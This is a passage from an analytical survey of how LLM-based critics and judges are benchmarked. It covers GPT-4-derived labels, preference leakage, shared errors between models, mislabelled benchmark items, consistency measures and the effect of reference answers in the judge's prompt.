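| JudgeLM, 7 billion | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 9.8 points | −1.9 points |
| Prometheus, 13 billion | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.228 (correlation) | 0.122 (correlation) |
| PandaLM, 7 billion | GPT-3.5 | People | 4.6 points | −6.8 points |
| Auto-J, 13 billion | People | People | 10.9 points | −3.3 points |

The entry for Auto-J's training labels may be incomplete, because Lan and colleagues list Auto-J among the critics trained on GPT-4's critiques. Both descriptions would be true if people chose the better answer and GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Auto-J has a second test set, in which GPT-4 grades written critiques.

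The trained critics did better relative to GPT-4 on the two tests with GPT-4 labels than on the other two, as circularity would predict. The pattern is less clear relative to GPT-3.5, since Auto-J had a larger lead on human labels than JudgeLM had on GPT-4's. Four tests are also too few to isolate the effect of the labels, because the critics differ in size and base model, and the tests differ in their answers and scoring. GPT-4 also benefits less from Prometheus's labels, which are intended grades, than it would from grades it gave as a judge.

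PandaLM was trained on labels from GPT-3.5 and beat GPT-3.5 by 4.6 points on a test labelled by people. This is evidence that a model trained on another model's labels can do more than copy its judgments, since agreement with GPT-3.5 cannot explain a higher score than GPT-3.5's. PandaLM's familiarity with the test's format and type of question might explain the lead. The version of GPT-3.5 in the comparison may also differ from the one that wrote the labels.

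The labels can also favour GPT-4 when it is the general model in the comparison. GPT-4 agreed with the GPT-4 labels on JudgeLM's test only 84% of the time, so its judgements change with the version or the prompt. They change much less when the version and the task stay the same. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the answers in Vicuna Bench and MT-Bench several times, and its grades correlated at 0.925 and 0.952 with its own earlier grades. Prometheus's much lower correlations on these two sets don't show that its judgement is worse, because the reference grades were GPT-4's own.

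### Prometheus on labels from people

Kim and colleagues also compared the models with human graders on 45 items, each with its own rubric. The correlation with human grades was 0.897 for Prometheus, 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the result does not show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 agrees better with people. Prometheus's lead over GPT-3.5 is far too large to be chance, and it does not depend on GPT-4's labels. Kim and colleagues left out maths and coding questions, and say that GPT-4 is still hard to beat on those.

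Prometheus did less well on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs of answers in which people marked the more helpful, honest or harmless one. It chose correctly on 175 pairs, GPT-3.5 on 174 and GPT-4 on 196. Prometheus had not been trained to choose between answers, and it had no reference answers for this test. The two results show that Prometheus is much better than GPT-3.5 at the task it was trained for but no better at choosing between answers.

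Nine crowd workers, in three groups, also compared critiques from two models at a time and chose the better one. They preferred Prometheus's critique in 58.62% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 79.57% of comparisons with GPT-3.5. They rejected GPT-4's critiques mainly for being too general and Prometheus's mainly for being too harsh.

Prometheus wrote better critiques than GPT-4, even though it was trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote. One likely reason is that GPT-4 had more information when it wrote the training data. It was given the grade each answer was supposed to earn and could write a critique to match, whereas in the comparison it had to work out the grade itself. A score that measured only similarity to the critiques GPT-4 writes without being given the grade would have missed Prometheus's advantage and favoured GPT-4.

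### CriticEval's reference critiques

GPT-4 can influence the evaluation of written critiques through the reference critique as well as the grade. In CriticEval, GPT-4 Turbo drafted a critique of each answer and was given the correct solution for maths and coding problems. Human annotators then reviewed the drafts and revised 25.22% of the critiques of single answers, 34.83% of the comparisons between two answers, and 48.37% of the corrected answers. About three quarters of the reference critiques for single answers are therefore GPT-4 Turbo's unrevised text.

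Lan and colleagues started from GPT-4's drafts for practical reasons. In a trial, people who wrote critiques from scratch overlooked obvious problems. Writing all the critiques by hand would have cost about $29,000 at the $8 per critique that an earlier project had paid. Other models' drafts were much worse than GPT-4's and would have needed more correction. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks such as general chat.

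GPT-4 Turbo gave its own critiques of single answers 7.84 on the 10-point scale, where these references count as an 8. InternLM2-20B, the best openly available model in the main comparison, received 6.03, and the three trained critics received at most 4.21.

This procedure favours GPT-4, which drafted the references, took the test and graded it. If it received an 8 wherever the annotators had kept its draft, it would need an average of only about 7.4 on the revised items to reach 7.84. If GPT-4 misses a flaw when drafting a reference and the annotator does not notice, it can miss the flaw again in the test without losing marks, while another critic that finds it may lose marks for departing from the reference. The advantage is probably smaller in maths and coding, where GPT-4 had the solution when it drafted the references but not when it took the test.

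The three trained critics might also benefit, since all of them learned from critiques that GPT-4 generated. Any benefit was too small to make them competitive with InternLM2-7B, but there may still have been a small one. UltraCM's written critiques scored 0.42 points higher than those of Llama 2 13B chat, while its correlation with the human grades was 9.1 points lower (on a scale of 100). GPT-4 may have overrated UltraCM's critiques because of their style, or critique training may have taught UltraCM to describe flaws but not to score them accurately.

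Even the human grades in that comparison came partly from GPT-4. GPT-4 first rated each answer from 1 to 7, and the annotators then adjusted its ratings. It also picked the better of two answers, and people then checked its choice. Only the grades for other models' critiques came from three people working without a GPT-4 draft.

### Do GPT-4's grades track human ones?

Lan and colleagues tested the grader on 450 critiques from GPT-3.5, Qwen-72B, InternLM2-20B, Mistral-7B and ChatGLM3-6B. Three people also graded the critiques. The table shows the correlations with human grades, multiplied by 100.

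| What was graded | GPT-4 with the reference | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected answers | 82.10 | 87.04 |
| Comparisons of two answers | 70.27 | 76.55 |

This is good evidence that GPT-4 ranks these five models' output much as people do. It does not show whether GPT-4 favours its own critiques or those of models trained on its output, because the sample contains no critiques from GPT-4 or a trained critic. The human graders also followed the same protocol as GPT-4, so if it included the reference critiques, an error in a reference could have skewed both sets of grades.

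A separate test with critiques of single answers is more relevant to the question, because the critiques came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Auto-J and UltraCM. On the development set, GPT-4's grades had a correlation of 66.18 with people's grades, compared with 79.03 for the average person. Without the reference critiques, GPT-4's correlation fell to 47.26. The references make GPT-4 a better grader, so errors in them can also affect its grades.

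Even if GPT-4's grades correlate with human grades over all the critiques, GPT-4 may still favour its own. If it graded each of its own critiques half a point too high, the order of the critiques would change little. Finding such a bias would require comparing the average human grade with the average GPT-4 grade for each critic separately.

### Preference leakage

A related bias has a direct test. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that grades a student's answers is related to the model that generated the student's training data. They define *preference leakage* as an inflated score caused by that relation. The student picks up features such as the generator's style, and the judge rewards them regardless of quality. The judge can be related to the generator in three ways:

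- The judge and the generator are the same model.
- One of them inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its output.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Li and colleagues gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each large model's answers. They used versions of the small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that the models would not already have learned another model's style. The fine-tuned models then answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged the answers in pairs.

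To measure the bias, take the win rate a that a student gets from its own teacher and the win rate b that it gets from the other student's teacher. The leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

(a − b) / (a + b)

The score is zero if the two judges agree about the students. If the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, a score of 23.6% means each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins, while the other judge gives that student about 38%.

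| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias is large in both comparisons with Gemini and practically absent between GPT-4o and Llama. The score compares two judges with each other, so it cannot detect a preference they share. GPT-4o and Llama may both score each other's students fairly, or they may both favor the same style.

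Li and colleagues next varied the relation between judge and generator, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score was still 19.3% to 22.3% when the generator was a small model that had learned from the judge. It fell to 8.9% when the related models GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged instead, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The training method also mattered, since learning from the teacher's choices between two answers gave a score of only 5.2%, and showing the student a few of the teacher's answers in the prompt gave none. Within the model families they tested, the smallest students had the highest scores, which is a reason for caution when comparing small critics with large general models.

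Style and format seem to account for much of the effect. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own student models' answers, but a small trained classifier told the answers of three student models apart 82.4% of the time.

None of these results uses human labels, so they show that judges disagree but not which one is wrong. Li and colleagues also collected human-labelled pairs with one answer from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the student when the other answer was better was 17.8 points higher than the rate of the opposite error. An adjustment based on a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points, while telling GPT-4 about the problem did not help. Some of the difference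 could come from features that GPT-4 would rate highly in any model's answers, such as length, so a comparison with an unrelated judge would make the result more convincing.

### From graded answers to graded critiques

Li and colleagues had models judge answers to users' questions, whereas CriticEval has GPT-4 grade critiques. Their result applies to CriticEval only if a critic trained on GPT-4's critiques picks up a recognisable style of criticism and GPT-4 rewards that style as it does in answers. Both conditions are plausible, since critics like Auto-J learn by imitating whole texts, the kind of training that produced the most leakage.

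One must also assume that the reference critique does not remove the bias. A reference gives GPT-4 something besides style to judge by, and Lan and colleagues found no sign that longer critiques got higher grades. But a reference in GPT-4's own words may make similar wording look correct. Li and colleagues found little leakage on maths questions and more on subjective ones. The tasks where GPT-4's drafts most influenced the annotators were also open-ended, so the two biases could add up there.

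The size of the effect is harder to apply here. Li and colleagues measured win rates between pairs of students, and a small preference can change those a lot when the students are close. The same preference might only slightly change a grade on a 1-to-10 scale. If the critic's teacher was an earlier GPT-4 and the grader is GPT-4 Turbo, the 8.9% for related models is also a better guide than the 23.6% for identical ones. Preference leakage concerns text, so a test that scores only verdicts has no style to reward. The danger in such a test is that the critic copies mistaken verdicts.

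### Measuring shared errors

The worked example showed that the effect of GPT-4 labels depends on how many errors a critic shares with GPT-4. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, measured shared errors among 18 models from six families, using questions with known answers. This was difficult because any two models tend to fail together on hard questions, even if they have nothing else in common.

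They therefore estimate the difficulty d of each question from the share of the other 16 models that get it wrong. From this they estimate the probability that each of the two models fails, p and q. If the models are independent at a given difficulty, they fail together with probability pq. The *Behavioral Entanglement Index* (BEI) is the average over all questions of

(1 − d) × (F − pq)

where F is 1 if both models fail and 0 otherwise. Suppose that only 10% of the other models fail a question, and that p and q are both 0.1. A joint failure then adds 0.9 × (1 − 0.01), or 0.89, to the sum. If 80% of the others fail and p and q are 0.8, it adds only 0.07.

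A second measure, *Cumulative Information Gain* (CIG), is how often two models choose the same wrong option on a multiple-choice question, beyond what the option's general appeal would explain. It is uninformative for right-or-wrong verdicts, because two mistaken critics always give the same verdict.

The highest BEI, 0.0525, was between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, both with 70 billion parameters. In the worked example, the general model ties with the student when it shares 7.5 errors per 100 items with the teacher. This is 6 more than chance, or an excess of 0.06 before any weighting for difficulty. The figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a general model would have to be a close relative of the teacher to offset the student's advantage. Kuai and colleagues also found significant links between different companies' models, for example between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet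 in their choice of wrong options. Using a general model from another company therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

Kuai and colleagues then had Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini judge the models' answers to other questions. For each judge and model, they took the share of the judge's approvals that were correct across all models and subtracted the share that were correct for that model. The difference had a Spearman correlation of 0.508 with BEI and 0.520 with CIG. On a separate set of maths problems, the correlations were 0.441 and 0.457.

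These correlations fit the idea that judges overlook errors they would make themselves, but they may also arise because the shortfall partly measures how weak a model is. Suppose a judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. About 98% of the answers it approves will be correct if the model that wrote them is right 90% of the time, but only 82% if that model is right half the time. The link with BEI also depends on the weighting. Without the factor 1 − d, the correlation was 0.289 on the first set of questions and 0.032 in maths.

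Shared errors also limit how much a benchmark gains from replacing GPT-4's labels with a vote among several models. Kuai and colleagues combined the three judges' verdicts on 500 questions. A simple majority was correct 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%. Also giving less weight to judges with shared errors raised it only to 88.2%.

Human labels avoid the problem, and comparing two critics takes relatively few of them. When both critics give the same verdict of right or wrong, they are both correct or both mistaken, so the item doesn't affect which one is more accurate. In the worked example, the student and the general model disagree on 27.6 of every 100 items. If people labelled only those, they would find the general model correct on 19.8 and the student correct on 7.8, which recovers the true difference of 12 points.

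## Wrong labels in the answer key

GPT-4 is not the only source of wrong labels. People, test programs and older datasets supply them too, often for reasons unrelated to how either critic judges. Suppose a critic gives the correct verdict on a share a of the items, there are only two possible verdicts, and a random share e of the labels are wrong. As with a teacher whose errors are independent of the critic's, the expected score is

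a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

When there are two possible labels and a fraction e of them are wrong, the expected gap between two critics' scores is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 5% of the labels wrong, a 10-point lead becomes 9 points. The better critic still has the higher expected score as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When a critic has to pick one of four answers, the factor is 1 − 4e/3, provided the mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options.

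Random errors in the answer key favour the worse critic because they shrink the measured gap between the two. Papers often claim that a small trained critic comes close to a large general model, and these errors make that claim easier to support. If the trained critic is actually better, the errors hide part of its lead.

The distortion matters most when both critics are nearly perfect. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 items if 5% of the labels are wrong.

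| True accuracy | True errors | Errors counted | Critic's own | Caused by the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 59 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 94.1 |
| 97% | 30 | 77 | 28.5 | 48.5 | 92.3 |

The weaker critic makes three times as many errors as the stronger one, but the benchmark records only 1.3 times as many. About 84% of the stronger critic's apparent errors come from wrong labels in the answer key.

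Random mistakes in the key can reverse such a ranking only by chance. If the two critics' errors are independent, the noisy key roughly doubles the probability that the weaker critic scores higher on a 500-item test, to a little over 1%.

Wrong labels distort a comparison more when one critic makes the same mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 labels are wrong because the labellers favoured the longer answer. A trained critic with the same bias agrees with all five, while a general model rejects them. On the other 95 items, the critic is right 89 times and the general model 92 times. The critic therefore scores 94% and the general model 92%, although their true accuracies are 89% and 97%. A critic can pick up such errors from its teacher or from any rule that shaped both its training data and the test.

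### An audit with 114 models

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks. Four test critics (RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), and the other three contain multiple-choice questions in maths and science. They ran 114 models from 2023 to 2026, including six reward models, on 20,986 items.

On a correctly labelled item, strong models should match the key more often than weak ones. If they match it less often, the label is probably wrong. Item response theory, which comes from the study of exams, describes each item by a curve:

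P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and s is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel estimated the models' abilities from items on which success followed the general ranking. They then fitted each item's curve twice, first with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the item if the curve with d = 0 fitted better.

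To check the flags, they gave GPT-5.4 the arguments of up to three models that agreed with each label and up to three that disagreed, and asked whether the label was correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective labels, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Of the 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. These figures imply that about 6 to 7% of the items analysed have such a label. Simply ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the label worked nearly as well, with 91.5% of the top 200 labels wrong.

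| Benchmark | Items analysed | Flagged | Share | Most affected part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | Chat, 13% |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | Precise instructions, 21% |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | Hard chat pairs, 32% |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | Knowledge, 14% |
| Maths and science questions | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% | GPQA (graduate-level science), 4% |

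Labels are flagged more than ten times as often in the benchmarks for critics as in the ordinary question sets. If every flagged label were wrong and the mistakes were random, the measured gaps between models on the four benchmarks for critics would be 8 to 17% smaller than the true gaps. Random mistakes at that rate would not turn a clear loss into a win, but wrong labels in these benchmarks usually have a systematic cause.

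A flagged item may still have a correct label. Six of the flagged items come from GPQA, whose answers independent experts had confirmed. On such items, weak models guess while strong models choose the same tempting wrong option, which produces the same pattern of answers as a wrong label.

### How labels go wrong

Wrong labels most often arise when a benchmark uses the way an answer was constructed as a proxy for its quality. RM-Bench writes each answer in three styles, and its hard pairs compare a less elaborate correct answer with a more elaborate flawed one. Sometimes the shorter version no longer answers the prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labelled better restates the task in a single sentence, while the answer labelled worse contains a working program, so a critic that picks the program is marked wrong.

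Other labelling rules fail in similar ways. One part of RewardBench uses GPT-4's grades. In one example, about Japanese business etiquette, the preferred answer falsely claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings, while the rejected answer is shorter and accurate. In RM-Bench's code section, an answer that passed the unit tests is labelled correct, although it returns one number where the task requires two. In JudgeBench, two answers to a maths problem both reach the right result, and the label depends only on how they present the final letter.

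Benchmarks also inherit mistakes from the datasets they reuse. One question in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The answer key lists 150 instead of 240, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option. For a JudgeBench problem about a hawk dropping its prey, the correct answer is 209.1 metres, but MMLU-Pro, the source dataset, lists 198.7. The two responses being compared give 198.7 and 202.7, so both are wrong.

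Some items have no single best answer. For example, one RewardBench pair contains two reasonable slogans for an environmental charity. Labeling one as better does little harm among thousands of training examples, but on a test it gives a critic a point for sharing the labeler's taste.

### Whom the flagged labels favour

Land and Bikel found that most of the reward models did not agree with the flagged labels more often than general models did. These reward models' rates of agreement fell within the range of the other models, both on the benchmarks for critics and on the factual questions. Training on human preferences evidently does not by itself make a critic reproduce these labelling mistakes.

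But the range of general models includes many weak ones. The method flags items on which stronger models tend to agree with the key less, so where the flagged labels are wrong, the best general models tend to lose the most points. A reward model that behaves like an average general model on these items still gains points relative to the best one.

Skywork's V2 critic with 8 billion parameters, built on Llama, was the clear exception among the reward models. It agreed with the flagged labels on the critic benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other reward models. If these rates held for all 139 flagged items in RewardBench 2, the difference would amount to about 4 points, roughly half of the 7- to 9-point lead that Skywork's V2 critics had over Gemini 2.5 Flash on that benchmark. The effect would be larger if Gemini agreed with the flagged labels less often than the other reward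 models do.

This adds to the suspicion raised by Wang's JudgeBench test, since a model that had seen the labels would also reproduce the wrong ones. Land and Bikel suggest that the cause was accidental contamination, or training data and model selection that had adapted to public benchmarks. They could not tell which without the V2 training data. They also do not rule out that the model learned the same labelling habits another way, for example from training pairs made by similar rules.

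The audit may favour general models. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading other models' arguments, and most of the 114 models are general models. If the strong ones shared a mistake that a trained critic avoided, the audit could count the critic's correct verdict as agreement with a wrong label. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that does not rule out a mistake common to many models. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and confirmed many of the errors, though they sometimes found GPT-5.4 too ready to defend a label that was a matter of taste. Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2, which had the highest flag rate of the four benchmarks for critics, so the audit did not make Land's own benchmark look better than the others.

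### A specialised judge and GPT-6 on corrected labels

In a smaller audit, errors in the answer key reversed the result of a comparison. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns only a verdict and a probability for each possible label. TypeSafe has not published JEV's size or training data, so this specialised judge may not be a fine-tuned language model. Each JEV judgement costs about 1/277 as much as one from GPT-6 at low reasoning effort.

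The reversal occurred on 240 answers from HaluEval, two for each of 120 questions. The judge receives a question, some evidence and an answer, and classifies the answer as supported by the evidence or not. In each pair, one answer is labelled correct and the other hallucinated, meaning that it contradicts the evidence or adds something unsupported.

| Labels | JEV | GPT-6 | JEV's errors | GPT-6's errors |
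|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.7% | 30 | 32 |
| Corrected | 95.8% | 98.3% | 10 | 4 |

Li and colleagues rechecked all 36 answers on which at least one of the two judges disagreed with the key, and six on which both agreed with it. One team member labelled them without seeing the key or the judges' verdicts. The team had planned for a second person to label them too, but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead. The two sets of labels differed on three answers. An author settled those after seeing the overall results, but not the labels or verdicts for individual items.

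The corrections changed 28 labels. On 24 of these answers, both judges had given the same verdict and the key was wrong, so correcting those labels raised both scores equally. Of these 24 answers, 23 had been labelled hallucinated although the evidence supported them, which is about a fifth of the 120 answers with that label. On the full set of 3,000 HaluEval answers, both judges seemed to miss about a fifth of the hallucinated ones, so many of these apparent misses may be errors in the key.

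The other four corrections reversed the ranking. The judges disagreed on ten answers, and the original key marked JEV right on six of them. After the recheck, GPT-6 was right on eight and JEV on two. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The paper's 95% interval for GPT-6's lead is 0.4 to 5.0 points, which barely excludes zero.

The recheck covered only answers where at least one judge disagreed with the key. This does not bias the gap between the judges, because it includes every answer on which their verdicts differed. But the recheck could miss wrong labels that both judges had accepted, so their scores of 95.8% and 98.3% may be too high.

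JEV's original lead was only two answers. On all 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 led by 88.4% to 87.3% even with the original labels. The example therefore shows how easily wrong labels can reverse a close result on a small test, not that they had hidden a large advantage. Correcting the labels also reversed the ranking by Brier score, which measures the squared error of the judges' probabilities (lower is better). JEV scored better with the original labels (0.176 to GPT-6's 0.245), and GPT-6 scored better with the corrected ones (0.032 to JEV's 0.062).

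Li and colleagues rechecked samples from two other benchmarks in the same way, and the human labels favoured GPT-6 more than the original keys did on both:

| Benchmark | Items in the sample | GPT-6's lead, original labels | GPT-6's lead, human labels | Disputed items won by GPT-6, by JEV, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | 1.3 points | 3.0 points | 17, 5, 7 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 14.6 points | 16.0 points | 57, 1, 11 |

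The change on JudgeBench is about what random errors in 4% of the labels would produce, since 16.0 × (1 − 2 × 0.04) = 14.7. The wrong labels slightly reduced GPT-6's measured lead, but JEV's disadvantage was obvious anyway. The RewardBench result is less reliable because the person and Claude disagreed on 21 of the 50 items they checked, so an author's judgement settled many of the labels.

Li and colleagues work at Carnegie Mellon University. They list no support from TypeSafe but thank OpenAI, which makes GPT-6, for API credits. The first annotator knew the purpose of the study but not which judge had given which verdict. This blinding makes deliberate favouritism unlikely, though a second independent person would have made the labels more convincing.

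### Consistency tests without a key

A test can also avoid the key altogether by checking whether a critic contradicts itself. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced SAGE, a set of 650 questions with six answers each. The critic compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question, in both orders, and may declare a tie. SAGE measures two kinds of inconsistency:

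- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs on which the critic's verdict changes when the order changes. If 3 of the 15 pairs produce contradictory verdicts, it is 0.2.
- *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of verdicts one would have to change to get a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. A critic that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders has an instability of 0, but at least two of its verdicts have to change, one for each order of some pair.

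The answers in the easy version come from six models of very different ability, while those in the hard version all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the critic has to notice finer differences. The critics were about three times as inconsistent on the hard version. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Having a critic write its own marking criteria first reduced instability by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%.

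Feng and colleagues also tested six fine-tuned judges and report that most specialised fine-tuning made them more consistent. This is evidence that critique training improves something other than agreement with a flawed key. It does not show that the trained judges became more accurate, because training can also make a critic apply a bad rule more consistently.

People were also inconsistent on complex tasks, where their instability was 0.332, meaning they contradicted themselves on about a third of the pairs. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels may not be a reliable standard. The result is a good reason to distrust one person's choice between two similar answers, but a weaker reason to distrust labels based on a known solution, a careful check of the evidence or the votes of several people.

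Feng and colleagues found that consistency correlated with accuracy across 13 general models, at about 0.8 on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and 0.88 to 0.89 on RewardBench 2. Some of SAGE's questions come from RewardBench 2, so the second correlation is not fully independent. The correlation may be weaker among trained critics, because a developer can train for consistency directly, as Whitehouse and colleagues did with one version of J1.

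Inconsistency does put a ceiling on accuracy. If a critic contradicts itself on a share i of the pairs, at most one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs can be right, so its average accuracy over both orders cannot exceed

1 − i/2

With i = 0.25, the limit is 87.5%. Consistency does not guarantee a corresponding minimum. A critic that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself on a pair and ranks all six answers without a violation, however bad its choices are. A reward model also gets a perfect result on both measures, whether or not it can find a flaw, because its scores always form a ranking. SAGE can therefore expose an unreliable critic, but using it to compare a reward model with a general model would favour the reward model by design.

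## Reference answers in the critic's prompt

Some benchmarks put a *reference answer*, a correct or model answer to the original question, in the critic's prompt beside the answer under review. The critic can then compare the two, which is often easier than finding the error unaided. Such a benchmark is therefore not a good test of error-finding, even if its answer key is perfect.

Suppose a bakery fills 14 boxes with 12 rolls each and has 9 left over, and the task is to find how many rolls it baked. The solution under review has 14 × 12 = 158 and 158 + 9 = 167. Without a reference, a critic has to redo the multiplication to find that 14 × 12 is 168. If the prompt also gives the correct total, 177, the critic can compare it with 167 and write "incorrect" without multiplying anything. The critic still has to find the mistake to explain it, but if the reference includes the working, it can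 do this by comparing the two solutions line by line.

A benchmark can also show the reference only to the critique's grader. The grader then knows that a good critique should mention the multiplication, which affects how well it marks critiques, but the critic still has to find the error itself. CriticEval's GPT-4 grader uses reference critiques in this way when models criticise answers.

When the trained critic and the general model both see the same reference, neither has a direct advantage. The reference can still help the smaller model more, because it removes the need to solve the problem, and that is where size should matter. Suppose a critic's verdict is right 95% of the time when it can solve the question and 50% of the time when it cannot. A large model that solves 90% of the questions and a small one that solves half of them would have these accuracies:

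large: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905

small: 0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.725

If a reference answer raises both the small trained critic and the large model to 95%, the 18-point gap disappears. The small critic could then tie with the large model but still be unable to replace it on questions without a reference.

The example assumes that both models use the reference equally well. If the small model often misreads it and reaches only 75%, the gap grows to 20 points. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether references favour small or large critics.

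### Prometheus's input

Prometheus's prompt consists of the question, the answer to grade, the rubric, and a reference answer that would deserve a 5. The critic writes its critique and then the grade. Kim and colleagues put a fixed phrase between the two, because without it the output tended to break down.

The Prometheus paper reports training versions of the critic with part of the input missing. Leaving out the reference answer hurt performance the most, which the paper attributes to the critic then having to solve the task itself. This is good evidence that Prometheus depends on its references. But the experiment varied only the trained critic's input, so it does not show how much GPT-4 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would have lost without a reference. If GPT-4 would have lost less than Prometheus did, the references account for part of Prometheus's lead over GPT-4 on Feedback Bench.

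Prometheus did worse on HHH Alignment, where it had no reference answers, which fits that suspicion. But the drop could also be because choosing between two answers was an unfamiliar task.

### Judges that cannot answer the question

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) supports the idea that a model's ability to judge answers is related to its ability to solve the questions. It compared language models' judgements with human labels of whether an answer was correct. The models agreed with the labels much less on questions they could not answer correctly themselves. If a model can answer most of the questions, high overall agreement with people can hide this weakness.

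Krumdick and colleagues then gave the judges reference answers of different quality. Qwen 2.5 7B with good human-written references agreed with the human labels better than the much stronger GPT-4o did with model-written references. A team that has reliable references may therefore do well with a small judge. But because the two judges had different references, the comparison does not show which of them gains more from the same one.

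### Reference critiques in CriticEval

CriticEval has a direct test of who gains more. Besides GPT-4 Turbo, Lan and colleagues had three other general models grade critiques with and without the reference critique. The table shows how well the grades correlated with human ones (×100):

| Model | With reference | Without | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.18 | 47.26 | 18.92 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 38.97 | 22.35 | 16.62 |
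| Claude Instant | 36.88 | 19.88 | 17.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.28 | 16.38 | 0.90 |

The references widened GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 30.9 to 48.9 points, the opposite of what the bakery example would suggest. GPT-3.5's correlation was so low that removing the references could not lower it much, and the model may have been unable to use them. The other three models, including GPT-4, benefited almost equally, although GPT-4 scored far higher than the other two.

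A reference critique did not ensure good judgement in other models either. On the test set, where every model had one, InternLM2-20B's correlation was only 3.95, not reliably different from zero, although it reached 58.61 when grading ordinary answers. Llama 2's correlation was 31.02 with 13 billion parameters and 28.32 with 70 billion.

These references are critiques, which are harder to use than a number such as 177. Two critiques can describe the same flaw in different words, or different flaws that are both real, so the judge has to understand them before it can compare them. GPT-4 Turbo had also drafted the references, which may have made them easier for it to use. Even so, the result shows that references don't always help weaker models most. They can favour the large general model when they take skill to use.

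### Gains by judge size

The most detailed evidence on reference answers comes from Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They had 11 general models choose the better answer in each pair from five human-labelled sets, most of which tested instruction following. GPT-4o wrote the references. The table gives each model's average accuracy over both orders of the answers, using the paper's own prompts for judging with and without a reference.

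| Judge | Parameters | Without reference | With reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 billion | 61.2 | 69.6 | +8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 74.5 | 77.4 | +2.9 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 72.3 | 77.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 71.8 | 79.4 | +7.6 |
| GLM-4 | 9 billion | 77.3 | 79.5 | +2.2 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 80.8 | 85.7 | +4.9 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 billion | 63.7 | 73.2 | +9.5 |
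| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 83.3 | 82.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 80.1 | 84.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 85.6 | 85.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 83.4 | 84.6 | +1.2 |

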